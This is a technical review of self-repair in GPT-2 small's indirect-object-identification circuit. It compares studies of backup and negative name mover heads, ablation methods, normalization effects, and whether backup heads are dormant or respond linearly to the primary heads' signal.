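Removing head 9.6 after the other two primary name mover heads raises the logit difference. Since 9.6 copies the right name, the later heads must increase their contribution by more than 9.6 had been adding. This is self-repair above 100%, and it shows why one can't judge a head's usefulness from a single removal.

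After the primaries are removed, removing six backups lowers the circuit's logit difference from 2.11 to 0.81, a loss of 1.30, or 62% of what was left. This is more than the 1.02 that Gong and colleagues found for all eight backups in the full model, perhaps partly because no head outside the circuit can compensate here. Neither loss measures recovery, because each includes what the backups were already contributing before the primaries were removed. To isolate the recovery inside the circuit, Wang and colleagues would also have had to remove the same six backups with the primaries in place.

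The order of removal also matters. Head 11.2 has the largest effect of the six, but Wang and colleagues removed it after four backups in layer 10. Because it is in layer 11, its output can change in response to their loss as well as to the loss of the primaries. Its 0.42 may therefore include contributions that shifted to it from those four heads, while the 0.23 for 10.10 is what remained after 11.2 and others had compensated.

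Heads 9.0 and 11.9 are missing from this sequence because Wang and colleagues tested them separately. With all the positive and negative name movers removed, the circuit's logit difference is 0.41. Restoring either 9.0 or 11.9 raises it to 0.45, so restoring both would presumably give about 0.49. The circuit at the bottom of the table, which still has these two heads and the negative name movers, scores 0.81. The gap of roughly 0.3 between 0.49 and 0.81 suggests that the negative name movers, taken together, now help the right answer. That would fit the positive effect Wang and colleagues saw for head 10.7 after their original knockout.

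The table's first row, with no head removed, should give the logit difference of the whole circuit. Wang and colleagues say elsewhere that the circuit achieves 87% of the full model's 3.56, which is 3.10, but the table starts from 2.62, or 74%. This discrepancy is too large for rounding, and the choice of $K$ cannot be responsible, because $K$ is empty for the first removal. The two figures may come from different samples of prompts or different versions of the circuit, but the paper does not include enough information to tell. The changes from row to row are probably more reliable than the values themselves, since each removal starts from the value where the previous one ended.

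Even with this caution, the circuit seems to repair itself less well than the full model. Removing the primaries lowers its logit difference by 0.51, or 19%, compared with 0.18, or 5%, for the full model. Gong and colleagues tested this with mean ablation, comparing how much removing the primaries changes the logit difference in the full model and in the circuit. The two changes differed by 0.30 for the documented circuit and by 0.47 for a circuit without the backups. Adding the eight backups closed only a little over a third of the gap, which is further evidence that heads outside the circuit take part in the repair.

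### Why the answer varies

The losses of 5% and 11% come from the same model and the same three heads, but one difference between the experiments is the prompts. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates with the names in both orders, while Gong and colleagues used a single template in which the indirect object's name always comes first. Gong and colleagues also had a lower starting score, so the absolute losses, 0.18 and 0.28, are proportionally closer than the percentages. In another of their runs with the single template, the score fell from 2.58 to 2.36, or 9%, so small differences between such percentages deserve little weight.

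Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, while Gong and colleagues used zero ablation, which can affect normalization more. If an ablation reduces the norm of the final residual stream, the last normalization divides by a smaller number, which enlarges every remaining contribution.

Rushing and Nanda describe this as a form of self-repair that needs no response from any head or MLP. Let $S$ be the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it. If all the other components write exactly what they wrote before, the logit changes by

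$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}} .$$

Replacing the output of a late head in Pythia-160M, a small open language model, with its output on unrelated text shrank the divisor on 91% of the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Mean ablation shrank it on 99% of these tokens, and zero ablation on 100%. For another head in the same model, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the correct word even though the head had been supporting it.

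In the IOI task, rescaling by itself can do very little. The same divisor applies to both names' logits, so the formula also works for the logit difference. Using the 2.574 and −2.519 from the first table, if the divisor shrinks enough to make $S/S'$ equal to 1.1, the change is −2.514, compared with −2.519 without rescaling. The remaining contributions nearly cancel, so there is almost nothing to enlarge. Rescaling begins to matter only once the later heads have changed what they write. At the same ratio, it would then account for about 0.2 of the damaged model's logit difference of 2.29.

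This rescaling can also inflate the individual rows of that table, since Gong and colleagues computed the contributions with the divisor from each run. But rescaling alone would have to multiply the backups' contribution by almost 3 to take it from 0.567 to 1.680. Gong and colleagues also repeated their removals with every normalization divisor in the model fixed at its intact value. The backups kept 81% of the growth in their effect, measured here on the model's whole output distribution and not only on the two names. Most of their response therefore doesn't come from normalization.

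The choice of intervention can change how the repair is divided among the heads even more than it changes the total amount of repair. In the name-swapping experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, the rise for negative name mover 10.7 was more than three times the combined reliable increases among the backups. By that measure, the negative name movers do most of the repair. Unlike a full knockout, the experiment stops halfway and leaves 10.0 alone. It also counts a head's total effect, whereas the table by Gong and colleagues counts its direct contribution. Any of these differences could change the division, so a statement such as "the backups do half of the repair" holds only for a particular intervention and way of counting.

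Which contributions count depends on the metric. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 copy both names, so they might get more credit, and the ranking of the eight heads might change, if the self-repair formula were applied to the logit of the correct name, as Rushing and Nanda do, rather than to the logit difference.

All of these figures are averages, and single prompts can behave very differently. Rushing and Nanda found that the repair of a given head varied widely from token to token in ordinary text and sometimes exceeded the head's lost contribution. Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, found similar variation within the IOI task. He mean-ablated sets of four to ten heads drawn from the primaries, the backups and the negative name movers, and tried to choose sets that would lower the logit difference by a target amount between 0.5 and 1.5. With his best model for predicting average effects, the average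 drop came within 0.35 of the target, but the drop on individual prompts missed it by about 1.0 on average, which is about as large as the typical target.

To check his method, Erramilli first ablated the three groups whole and reproduced the known backup behaviour. He then compared ways of predicting the damage from ablating sets of heads he had not yet tested. A model that added up a separate effect for each head was off by 0.486 on average. One that used the number of heads removed from each group, plus a term for removing primaries and negative name movers together, was off by 0.394. Adding terms for the other two pairs of groups, including primaries with backups, did not improve the predictions further.

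Erramilli cautions that this does not single out one pair of groups as the explanation, but it does support the view that the damage from losing the primaries depends heavily on the negative name movers, and that counting only what the backups gain misses much of the repair. His results also depended on the wording of the prompts. The intact model preferred the right name in 97.7% of cases on eight standard IOI templates, 86.7% on eight new templates, and only 57.8% on the worst of the new ones, which leaves much less of a logit difference for any head to recover.

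## What makes a backup head take over?

When the primary name movers stop writing "Mary" into the residual stream, some later heads attend more to "Mary" and copy the name more strongly. Wang and colleagues, who discovered this compensation, wrote that its mechanism was still unclear. McDougall and colleagues later traced it to the later heads' queries. They found that in the intact model, a primary head's output makes backup heads attend less to the name that the primary head has copied.

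The trigger seems to be the loss of this particular signal, not damage in general. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranks heads by how much the effect of ablating them grows after the primaries are removed, and a documented backup outranks a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time. Gong and colleagues also searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the primaries in depth, harm to the task and disturbance of the output. When they removed those sets instead, a backup outranked another head only 40% of the time, no better than chance.

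### From one head's output to another's attention

A later head computes its query at END from the residual stream there, which includes the output of primaries in earlier layers. It computes its keys and values for the two names from the stream at those names' positions. Attention only carries information forwards, so what a primary writes at END cannot reach the names. Removing that output therefore changes the later head's query but not its keys and values for the names. Researchers call this use of one head's output in another's query "query composition".

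Let $p$ be the primaries' combined output at END, $r$ the rest of the stream there, and $k_{\text{Mary}}$ the stream at "Mary". Leaving out normalization and constant terms, the later head's attention score for "Mary" is

$$s_{\text{Mary}} = r^\top W_{QK}\,k_{\text{Mary}} + p^\top W_{QK}\,k_{\text{Mary}} ,$$

where $W_{QK}$ is the product of the head's query and key matrices. For a typical backup the second term is negative, so the score rises when a knockout removes it.

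Suppose the first term is 2.0 for "Mary" and 1.0 for "John", and the primary heads lower the score for "Mary" by 1.5. In the intact model, the scores are 0.5 and 1.0, so the backup head gives "Mary" about 0.6 times as much attention as "John". Without the primary heads, the scores are 2.0 and 1.0, and "Mary" gets about 2.7 times as much attention as "John". The backup head now copies mostly "Mary", even though its OV matrix is the same.

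For the negative name movers, the second term is positive, so they attend more to a name that the primaries have copied, and they lower its logit. Knocking out the primaries therefore makes the backups copy "Mary" more and the negative heads suppress it less, and both changes raise the logit difference.

### Why the negative heads let up

In copy suppression, as McDougall and colleagues define it, a head attends to a word that earlier components already predict and lowers that word's logit. They tested both steps on the weights of head 10.7, using what they call a token's effective embedding, the first MLP's output for that token alone. GPT-2 small's later layers rely on this vector more than on the original embedding to identify a word.

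For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when head 10.7 attends to a word's effective embedding, that word is among the ten whose logits fall most. In a test of the attention step, the query was a word's unembedding vector, as if the model were predicting that word, and the keys were effective embeddings. The predicted word itself got the highest score for 95.7% of the vocabulary. The match was much weaker when effective embeddings served as both queries and keys, so the head isn't simply matching similar vectors. An ablation that removed everything 10.7 does except copy suppression preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions in ordinary web text.

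On IOI prompts, McDougall and colleagues measured how much each earlier component contributed to the difference between head 10.7's attention scores for "Mary" and for the first "John". The largest contributions came from heads 9.6 and 9.9 on the query side and the first MLP on the key side. They then replaced what the negative heads receive from the name movers with activations from ABC prompts. Afterwards, 10.7's attention to "Mary" exceeded its attention to the first "John" by only 0.08, and 11.10's by only 0.0006.

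Nearly all of the negative heads' preference for "Mary" therefore depends on the name movers. A head that suppresses both names equally doesn't reduce the logit difference, which is how these two heads supply their 39% of the repair. The edit may also explain why 10.7 had a slightly positive direct effect after the original knockout. "John" occurs twice, so a head that attends evenly to all the names would suppress "John" more than "Mary". The reported differences aren't enough to test this explanation, because they leave out attention to the second "John".

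Negative head 10.7 also affects the other negative head, 11.10. It reduces the signal for "Mary" in the residual stream before layer 11 reads it, which leaves less for 11.10 to suppress. Ahmad and colleagues saw this in their name-swapping experiment, where 11.10 responded weakly and unevenly to the shift in 9.6 and 9.9 until they shifted 10.7 as well. Its response then became regular and nearly four times as strong.

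The same change had little effect on the other heads, whose responses stayed between 0.73 and 1.08 times their earlier size. The backups in layer 11 can read the output of 10.7 as well as the outputs of the primaries, so 11.2 could have been responding mainly to the change in 10.7. If so, holding 10.7 fixed should have altered 11.2's response much more.

### Reading the direction of the response from the weights

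To show that the primaries turn backups away from a copied name, McDougall and colleagues used only the model's weights, without running a prompt. Write $e_A$ for the effective embedding of name $A$. A primary that attends fully to $A$ writes $W_{OV}\,e_A$. If a later head uses this vector as its query, its attention score for name $B$ is

$$M_{AB} = e_A^\top W_{OV}^\top W_{QK}\, e_B ,$$

with $W_{OV}$ taken from the primary and $W_{QK}$ from the later head. They calculated this matrix for 141 names, each a single token.

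The relevant entries are on the diagonal, where the copied name and the attended name are the same. They ranked each diagonal entry within its column. For "Mary", this compares the score when the primary copies "Mary" with the scores when it copies each of the other 140 names. Rank 1 means that copying "Mary" attracts more attention to "Mary" than copying any other name does, and rank 141 means that it attracts the least. For each pair of heads, they took the median rank over all the names, which would be near 71 if the copied name made no difference.

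The table gives these medians for the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues tested. Paired values are for the two primaries in layer 9, with the smaller value first. The last column repeats the rise in each head's contribution when 9.6 and 9.9 lose their signal. An asterisk marks rises that were not reliably different from zero.

| Head | Role | Median rank, layer 9 primaries | Median rank, 10.0 | Rise in contribution |
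|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | negative | 1, 1 | cannot read it | 0.89 |
| 11.2 | backup | 141, 141 | 141 | 0.13 |
| 10.2 | backup | 138, 139 | cannot read it | 0.08 |
| 11.6 | not on the list of eight | 138, 138 | 131 | 0.06 |
| 10.0 | primary | 112, 140 | – | 0.05 |
| 11.10 | negative | 1, 1 | 1 | 0.03* |
| 11.9 | backup | 39, 106 | 116 | 0.02 |
| 10.10 | backup | 136, 138 | cannot read it | 0.02 |
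| 10.6 | backup | 114, 134 | cannot read it | 0.01* |
| 10.1 | backup | 86, 128 | cannot read it | 0.00* |

The negative heads and 11.2 are at opposite extremes with every primary they can read. This may explain why, in the intact model, 11.2 attends more to the first "John" than to "Mary" and promotes the wrong name. The primaries copy "Mary", and their output pushes 11.2's attention away from that name. Head 10.2, which divides its attention equally between the two names, may be a milder case of the same effect.

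The weights also support the idea that primaries and backups are not sharply distinct. When the layer 9 primaries copy a name, 10.0 attends less to that name, as a backup does, even though 10.0 is itself a primary. *MURANO* (2026) remeasured the primaries' attention to the indirect object and found averages of 0.81 for 9.9, 0.74 for 9.6 and only 0.46 for 10.0. The lower average for 10.0 would be expected if the other two heads were reducing its attention, though it could have other causes.

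Of the eight listed backups, the account fits 11.2, 10.2 and 10.10 closely and 10.6 fairly well. Head 10.1 has one median near the neutral value of 71. For 11.9, one layer 9 primary even has a median of 39, so that primary's copying of a name tends to attract 11.9 to the same name. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are too early in the model to respond at all.

A rank also gives the direction of an influence but not its size. Heads 10.2 and 10.10 have almost the same medians, but the rise for 10.2 is nearly five times as large. A high rank doesn't make a head a backup either. Head 11.3 has medians from 119 to 139 but is not part of the circuit. To act as a backup, a head must also write the names it attends to, and this matrix doesn't show what the later head writes. It also leaves out word positions, the surrounding sentence and the MLPs between the two heads, all of which can affect attention on a real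 prompt.

### Which part of the primaries' output matters?

A natural guess is that the later heads respond to the model's growing prediction of "Mary". The primaries raise her logit by writing along her unembedding vector, $u = W_U[\text{IO}]$, and a later head could detect how much of that direction the stream contains. To test this, one can split the primaries' output into a part along $u$ and a part perpendicular to it:

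$$p = p_\parallel + p_\perp, \qquad p_\parallel = \frac{p \cdot u}{\lVert u \rVert^2}\,u .$$

McDougall and colleagues removed $p_\parallel$ from the input to the later heads' queries, while holding the normalization divisor fixed. They did the same to the output of 10.7, because it interacts with 11.10. If the backups had been responding to the prediction of "Mary", this removal should have triggered them much as a knockout does. But for most of the backups, the contribution to the logit difference hardly changed, so the part of the signal that controls them must be mainly in $p_\perp$.

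A second experiment varied the strength of the signal. The researchers copied the residual stream just before a later head, added a multiple of 9.9's output to the copy, and used it only to compute that head's query. They repeated this with only the part of 9.9's output along $u$, and with only the perpendicular part. In the negative heads, attention to "Mary" rose with the size of the addition in all three versions. In the backup heads, adding only the part along $u$ did not reduce attention to "Mary", though a reduction was expected because 9.9's output makes these heads attend less to that token.

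Even for 10.7, the predicted word's output direction is only part of the signal. In the breakdown of its attention scores, the part of each layer 9 primary's output perpendicular to $u$ contributed slightly more than the part along $u$. When McDougall and colleagues tried to reproduce 10.7's attention on web text using only the output direction of each word in the context, they preserved 25% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. Adding the directions of closely related words, and fitting a scale and an offset for every token, raised this to 61%.

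Of 6,000 test cases, 57 still differed clearly from the original model, and in 39 of those the strongest attention went to a capitalized word. Names are capitalized, so the simple version of copy suppression may be least adequate for the words that the IOI task uses.

These results are consistent with the median ranks because the vector $W_{OV}\,e_A$ in that calculation is everything a primary writes when it copies a name, including the parts that have no effect on the name's logit. The two tests together indicate that the controlling signal depends on which name the primary copied but is mostly outside that name's output direction. One head's output can vary in 64 dimensions and $u$ is a single direction, so many other directions could carry the signal.

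The content of the signal is still unknown. A primary may copy some information about the position of "Mary" along with the name, and the backups may avoid that position. S-inhibition heads send the name movers a similar position signal about "John". But position cannot be the whole explanation for 11.2 and 10.2, because their extreme ranks come from a calculation that doesn't involve positions. Another possibility is that the backups use a second representation of the name that identifies the word without predicting it. One could test these possibilities by feeding a backup's query the output of a primary that had read the same name at another position, or another name at the same position.

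### Query weights and the size of the response

Ahmad and colleagues asked whether the weights can predict how strongly each of the ten later heads responds. For every head they calculated how well the directions in which 9.6 and 9.9 can write line up with the directions that the head's queries read:

$$\frac{\lVert W_O\, W_Q W_K^\top \rVert_F}{\lVert W_O \rVert_F \,\lVert W_Q W_K^\top \rVert_F} .$$

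Here $W_O$ is the output matrix of the primaries, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the later head's query and key matrices, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the size of a matrix, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They made corresponding comparisons for the keys and values.

Ranking the heads by query alignment gave almost the same order as ranking them by response strength, with a rank correlation of 0.82 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlations for keys and values were −0.25 and −0.26, which are indistinguishable from zero with so few heads. The query result remained significant after correcting for the three channels tested ($p = 0.017$). Leaving out 11.10, which responds largely through 10.7, raised the correlation to 0.92. The researchers had a reason to exclude this head, but did so after seeing its odd response, so 0.82 is the safer figure.

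The lack of correlation for keys and values is expected from the layout of the prompt, since the primaries' output at END cannot reach the keys and values at the two names. The result for queries is more informative. It covers the primaries' whole range of possible outputs, not only the directions that predict names, so it is compatible with the finding that $p_\perp$ controls the backups.

This measure has no sign, however, so heads 10.7 and 11.2 can both score high even though the same signal attracts one to "Mary" and repels the other. The median ranks give the direction, but only the alignment gives a rough order of size. Neither measure identifies the signal. Ten heads in one model, only six of them listed backups, are also too few to show that the relationship would hold elsewhere.

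### What points the backups to "Mary"?

Losing the primaries explains why a backup's attention to "Mary" is no longer suppressed, but not why the backup then attends more to "Mary" than to "John". Without input from the name movers, the negative heads attend to "Mary" and the first "John" about equally. If the backups had no other signal, they would do the same, and their copying would not help the logit difference. But they attend more to "Mary" once the primaries are gone, so something else in the residual stream at END must distinguish the two names. This signal is part of $r$ in the attention score formula.

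The S-inhibition heads are the obvious candidates. They are in layers 7 and 8 and write at END, so all eight backups can read their output. Head 9.0 is the clearest evidence. It attends to "Mary" in the intact model but cannot read the output of any primary head, so whatever directs it there is already in the residual stream when layer 9 begins. The only known signal that fits is the S-inhibition heads' signal about which name and position to avoid.

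The experiments in which Wang and colleagues inverted this signal provide indirect support. Inverting both the name and the position took the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16. If one treats the result as a part that reverses with the signal plus a part that doesn't, the two parts are

$$\frac{3.55+3.16}{2} \approx 3.36 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{3.55-3.16}{2} \approx 0.20 .$$

Little of the model's preference, then, is independent of the S-inhibition heads. If the backups had a strong separate source of information about the right name, more of the preference would probably remain, unless other components cancelled their effect. But the experiment left the primary heads intact, so it doesn't show what guides the backups after the primaries are knocked out.

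*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) provides similar evidence. It searched for the smallest set of heads sufficient for the task, starting from a pool of 14 that included the four S-inhibition heads, two primary name movers and five of the backups. Three S-inhibition heads were enough to pass its threshold of 0.9, whereas no single head in the model scored above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466. This would be expected if the heads that copy names, including the backups, follow the S-inhibition heads. It could also occur if some backups did not, but the other name movers outweighed them.

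Tracing signals backwards from a backup's attention would be more direct. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) used this kind of tracing on 256 IOI prompts to identify the earlier heads that contribute heavily to a later head's attention scores. It found several redundant paths through the model, but it started from the primary name movers, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. The same procedure could start from a backup, such as 11.2 or 10.2, in a model with the primaries removed.

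Wang and colleagues disrupted the path from the S-inhibition heads to the primaries' queries. One could also run this test on the backups by first removing the primaries, then disrupting the same signal in the backups' queries alone.

It would be better to measure attention than the logit difference, which can mislead. When *MURANO* disrupted the S-inhibition signal to one primary at a time, the logit difference fell by 28.9% of the gap between the intact and corrupted prompts for 9.9 and by 22.8% for 10.0, but it rose by 4.9% for 9.6. Head 9.6 may still depend on the signal, because later heads may have responded to the change in its output. The evidence on 9.6 conflicts, though. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that swapping in its output from an ABC prompt raised the logit difference, but a similar replacement in *MURANO* caused one of the three largest drops for any head. A clearer case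 of the logit difference hiding a change is the mean ablation of all three primaries, which raised it slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520. In a test on 10.2, heads 11.2 and 11.10 could likewise mask any effect of the disruption.

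## Do the backup heads switch on, or were they working all along?

The name "backup" suggests that these heads do nothing until the primary name movers are ablated. Wang and colleagues give this impression in their introduction, where they write that the backups copy names only after that ablation. In their appendix, they write more cautiously that heads that had slightly helped the right answer before the ablation became the main contributors after it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* makes the stronger claim that losing the primaries activates dormant heads.

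Ahmad and colleagues (October 2026) disagree. They argue that each backup head responds to the primary name movers' signal in a fixed proportion on every ordinary run, and that a knockout only reveals this response.

### How dormant are the dormant heads?

Gong and colleagues call a backup dormant if ablating it barely changes the output while the primaries are in place, but changes it much more once they are gone. For a proof, they construct a perfectly dormant head. Leaving out details, the model's logits are

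$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[\,q + (1-q)\,a\,\big]\,w ,$$

where $w$ is the push towards the right answer, $q$ is 1 with the primaries and 0 without them, and $a$ is 1 when the backup works and 0 when it is ablated. With $q = 1$ the backup drops out of the formula, so ablating it does nothing. With $q = 0$ it supplies the whole of $w$.

The eight backup heads already contribute in the intact model. Together they directly supply 0.57 of its 2.57 logit difference, more than a fifth, and their contribution rises to 1.68 after the three primary heads are knocked out. Ablating a single backup lowers the logit difference by an average of 0.046 in the intact model and 0.102 when the primaries are missing, so nearly half of the average backup's effect is present before the knockout. In the intact model, the backups also put an average of 0.19 of their attention on "Mary", compared with 0.03 for other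 heads.

Gong and colleagues use head 10.6 as their example of a dormant backup. Its direct contribution triples from 0.07 to 0.21 when they zero the primary heads, while that of a random comparison head stays near zero. But 10.6 is better described as weak than dormant, because in the intact model it already puts 0.29 of its attention on "Mary" and its output slightly favours that name.

The size of the backups' outputs supports the same conclusion. Removing the primaries triples the backups' direct contribution, but their output vectors grow by only 15% on average. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 come too early in the model to change, so if the 15% is a simple average over the eight, the other six grow by about 20%. Most of the gain must therefore come from a change in what the heads write. A head that moves its attention from "John" to "Mary" would produce this pattern, since its output could stay about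 the same size while promoting a different name.

Head 10.2 comes closest to being dormant, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured only a small effect from it until they removed the primary name movers. But it does copy both names in the intact model, and head 11.2 is also active there, favouring the wrong name.

Researchers can also find likely backups without removing any heads. Gong and colleagues searched the intact model for heads that attend to "Mary" and whose weights copy names. The three with the largest direct contributions were the primaries. After the researchers excluded heads that were nearly as strong as the primaries, five weak name movers remained. Three were on the list of eight, and the other two were 11.1 and 11.6. When the researchers then removed the primaries, the direct contribution of this group rose by 0.187, compared with 0.047 for control heads from the same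 layers with similar effects in the intact model. The ability to copy "Mary" can therefore be detected before the primaries are removed, even in heads that make little use of it.

### Is there a threshold?

A head that contributes a little in the intact model could still stay at that level under mild damage and take over only when the damage passed some threshold. A full knockout can't test for this because it compares only the intact model and the fully damaged one.

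Gong and colleagues therefore removed the primaries one at a time, beginning with the one whose removal affects the task most:

| Primaries removed | Size of backups' output (intact = 1) | Average loss from ablating one backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 1.031 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 1.082 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 1.150 | 0.102 |

Both measures rise at every step, while both barely change for randomly chosen heads. But the steps are hard to compare because the three primary name mover heads differ in strength and position.

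In a finer test, the researchers kept all three primaries and scaled their outputs down by a quarter at a time. The average loss from ablating one backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104. Each step added 0.014 or 0.015, so the first reduction had about as much effect as the last. Although the paper calls the backup heads dormant, these figures are some of the best evidence against the idea that they switch on.

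Vaidyanathan and colleagues saw something similar when they varied the output of 9.9, a primary name mover. As they moved it gradually from its IOI value to its ABC value, the part of its effect that depends on the rest of the model grew roughly linearly. This part includes the effects of everything that reacts to 9.9, such as the negative name movers.

All these figures are averages, which can rise gradually even if heads switch on abruptly. If six heads each switched on at a different level of damage, their average would rise in small steps that might look like a line. The same would happen if a single head's threshold differed from prompt to prompt. Testing the heads separately addresses the first possibility but not the second.

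### Putting an ablation on a scale

Ahmad and colleagues did test the heads separately, in their name-swapping experiment. It moves the outputs of 9.6 and 9.9 from their values on the original sentence, $a(x)$, towards their values on the partner sentence, $a(x')$. With $m$ as the midpoint of these two values and $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$ as the difference, each step sets the output to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta .$$

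The number $\lambda$ is the dose. At $\lambda = 1$ the model is intact, at 0 the two heads favour neither name, and at −1 they favour "John" as strongly as they normally favour "Mary". Suppose one entry of a head's output is 5 on the original sentence and 1 on the partner. Then $m = 3$ and $\Delta = -4$, so the entry is 5 at a dose of 1, 4 at ½, 3 at 0 and 1 at −1.

Ordinary ablations also have a place on this scale. Replacing the entry with a value $v$ amounts to a dose of

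$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta} .$$

In the example, setting the entry to zero gives a dose of −1.5, which goes beyond a complete swap. Mean ablation, which averages over a balanced set of sentences, does better. Ahmad and colleagues found median doses of 0.03 for 9.6 and 0.00 for 9.9, almost exactly neutral. But the doses varied widely between prompts, falling outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of the pairs for 9.6 and 8% for 9.9.

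Let $E$ be a later head's contribution, again measured by exchanging its output for the one from the partner sentence. The law that the researchers propose is a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda .$$

The first term is the head's contribution at the neutral dose. The slope $\gamma$ measures how that contribution changes with the primaries' signal. A head with a negative slope, which Ahmad and colleagues call a counterweight, contributes more as the signal weakens, while a relay has a positive slope and contributes less.

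Head 11.2, for example, has a slope of −0.127. The paper doesn't give the head's "own" term, but if it were 0.05, the head would contribute 0.05 − 0.127 = −0.077 in the intact model, which harms the right answer. It would contribute −0.014 at a dose of ½, 0.05 at the neutral dose, and 0.177 at a dose of −1. The head would go from harmful to helpful while following the same rule throughout. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a larger reversal of the same kind in 11.2.

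A head with a negative slope can still help the intact model. Head 10.10 does, because its "own" term outweighs the part that comes from the primaries. Ahmad and colleagues' claim that these heads already oppose the primaries before any ablation is therefore true of the term $\gamma\lambda$ but often false of the head's whole contribution.

### Which heads follow the line?

The swap can affect ten of the heads that Ahmad and colleagues tested, including 11.6, which they count as a backup. A head passed if its slope was reliably different from zero, after correcting for testing several heads, and its response was not strongly curved.

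| Head | Role | Slope $\gamma$ | Standard error | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | negative | −0.886 | 0.021 | yes |
| 11.2 | backup | −0.127 | 0.010 | yes |
| 10.2 | backup | −0.084 | 0.006 | yes |
| 11.6 | not on the list of eight | −0.058 | 0.005 | yes |
| 10.0 | primary | −0.055 | 0.012 | yes |
| 11.10 | negative | −0.035 | 0.025 | no |
| 11.9 | backup | −0.018 | 0.002 | yes |
| 10.10 | backup | −0.018 | 0.007 | yes |
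| 10.6 | backup | −0.012 | 0.007 | no |
| 10.1 | backup | −0.004 | 0.006 | no |

All seven heads that pass have negative slopes, but only four of them are among the eight original backups. Head 11.10 fails because its response is curved, which Ahmad and colleagues trace to the influence of head 10.7. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 have no measurable slope.

At the bottom of the table, heads 10.10 and 10.6 fall on opposite sides of the line between passing and failing, but their slopes differ by less than 0.006, which is smaller than the standard error of either. The data can't show that one of these heads responds and the other doesn't.

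To check the lines, the researchers fitted them at doses of 1, 0 and −1 before running the experiment at ½ and −½. The median prediction was off by 0.23 standard errors. Two of the 40 predictions missed by more than two standard errors, both for head 10.7 at −½. Predictions this close would be hard to explain if the average response had a sharp threshold between the fitted doses.

But the new doses lie between the old ones, so although the test shows that the response is smooth, it doesn't show that the response is linear. Ahmad and colleagues developed the law on a true/false task in four larger models, where the response did curve slightly. A quadratic through the same three points predicted the responses at the extra doses with about a sixth of the line's squared error. Beyond a dose of −1 the line no longer holds, and in GPT-2 small eight of the ten heads depart from it before the dose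 reaches −7.

Heads that the swap cannot reach serve as a control. None of the 12 tested passed, and six didn't change at all. The other six had a median absolute slope of 0.0045, which must come from later components using these heads' unchanged outputs differently. Head 10.1's slope is no larger than this, but head 10.6's is nearly three times as large. The control is somewhat fragile. When the researchers refitted the lines without the intact model, the unreachable head 8.10 passed and two reachable heads failed.

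The results also depend on how one treats the partner sentence. A head's replacement output can come from an intact run on the partner or from a run in which 9.6 and 9.9 have been moved to the same dose. Ahmad and colleagues give a general formula,

$$E(u,v) = \text{own} + \gamma\,\frac{u+v}{2} ,$$

where $u$ is the dose on the original sentence and $v$ the dose on the partner. If both doses go from 1 to 0, the contribution changes by the full size of $\gamma$. If the partner stays intact, it changes by only half as much.

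The slopes in the table probably come from runs with an intact partner, since a figure caption in the paper describes the data that way. The paper gives head 11.10's slope as −0.035 in one analysis and −0.070 in another, which matches the expected factor of two. Under the other convention, all ten heads pass, including 10.1 and 10.6, although the held-out predictions are less accurate, with a median error of 0.41 standard errors. All ten probably pass because the same response produces a slope twice as large, which is easier to tell from zero. "No measurable slope" is therefore weak evidence that 10.1 and 10.6 don't respond.

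### Can both descriptions be right?

In one sense, every backup head's response must exist before the ablation. Disabling a head doesn't change GPT-2 small's weights, so the later heads respond according to a rule that training has already fixed. This would be true even of a head with a sharp threshold. Ahmad and colleagues make the more specific claim that the rule is close to a straight line, with a nonzero slope at the point where the model normally operates.

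That claim doesn't rule out dormancy as Gong and colleagues define it. Return to their perfectly dormant head, and let the primaries' strength $q$ take values between 0 and 1. Ablating the backup then removes $(1-q)\,w$. If one measures in units of $w$ and treats $q$ as the dose, this is

$$E(\lambda) = 1 - \lambda ,$$

a straight line with an "own" term of 1 and a slope of −1. The head contributes nothing in the intact model, yet it is a perfect counterweight. Dormancy concerns the height of the line at a dose of 1, while the standing response concerns its slope, and a head can have zero height and a steep slope at the same point.

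Several claims from the two sides are therefore compatible. Gong and colleagues found that the backups matter more after the primaries fail, and a response that was in place all along can explain this. A set of straight lines would also produce the even steps in their scaling experiment. The evidence doesn't support the statement in Wang and colleagues' introduction that the backups copy names only after an ablation. In the intact model, four of them behave like weak name movers, and two more copy both names.

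The real conflict would be over a head whose response is flat near a dose of 1 and rises only when the primary heads are badly damaged. Ahmad and colleagues call this genuine gating and say their work doesn't rule it out. They found no clear example in the IOI circuit, but they averaged each head's response over 300 pairs of sentences, which would smooth out thresholds that differ between sentences.

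### The conflict over head 10.6

Head 10.6 is the best candidate for such a case, since its direct contribution triples in one study and its slope is indistinguishable from zero in the other. A rough calculation shows how far apart these results are. In the intact model, 10.6 adds 0.07 in favour of "Mary" on the original sentence and, by symmetry, 0.07 in favour of "John" on the partner. Replacing its original output with its partner output should therefore reduce Mary's advantage over John by about 0.14. If moving 9.6 and 9.9 to the neutral dose affected 10.6 as much as zeroing the primaries does, the head would add 0.21 on the original sentence. With the partner left intact, the same replacement would then reduce Mary's advantage by 0.28, so the slope should be about −0.14. The measured slope is −0.012, and even two standard errors further from zero it would be only −0.026.

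Noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. The studies also used different sentences, but it seems more important that they disturbed different heads, in different ways, and measured different things.

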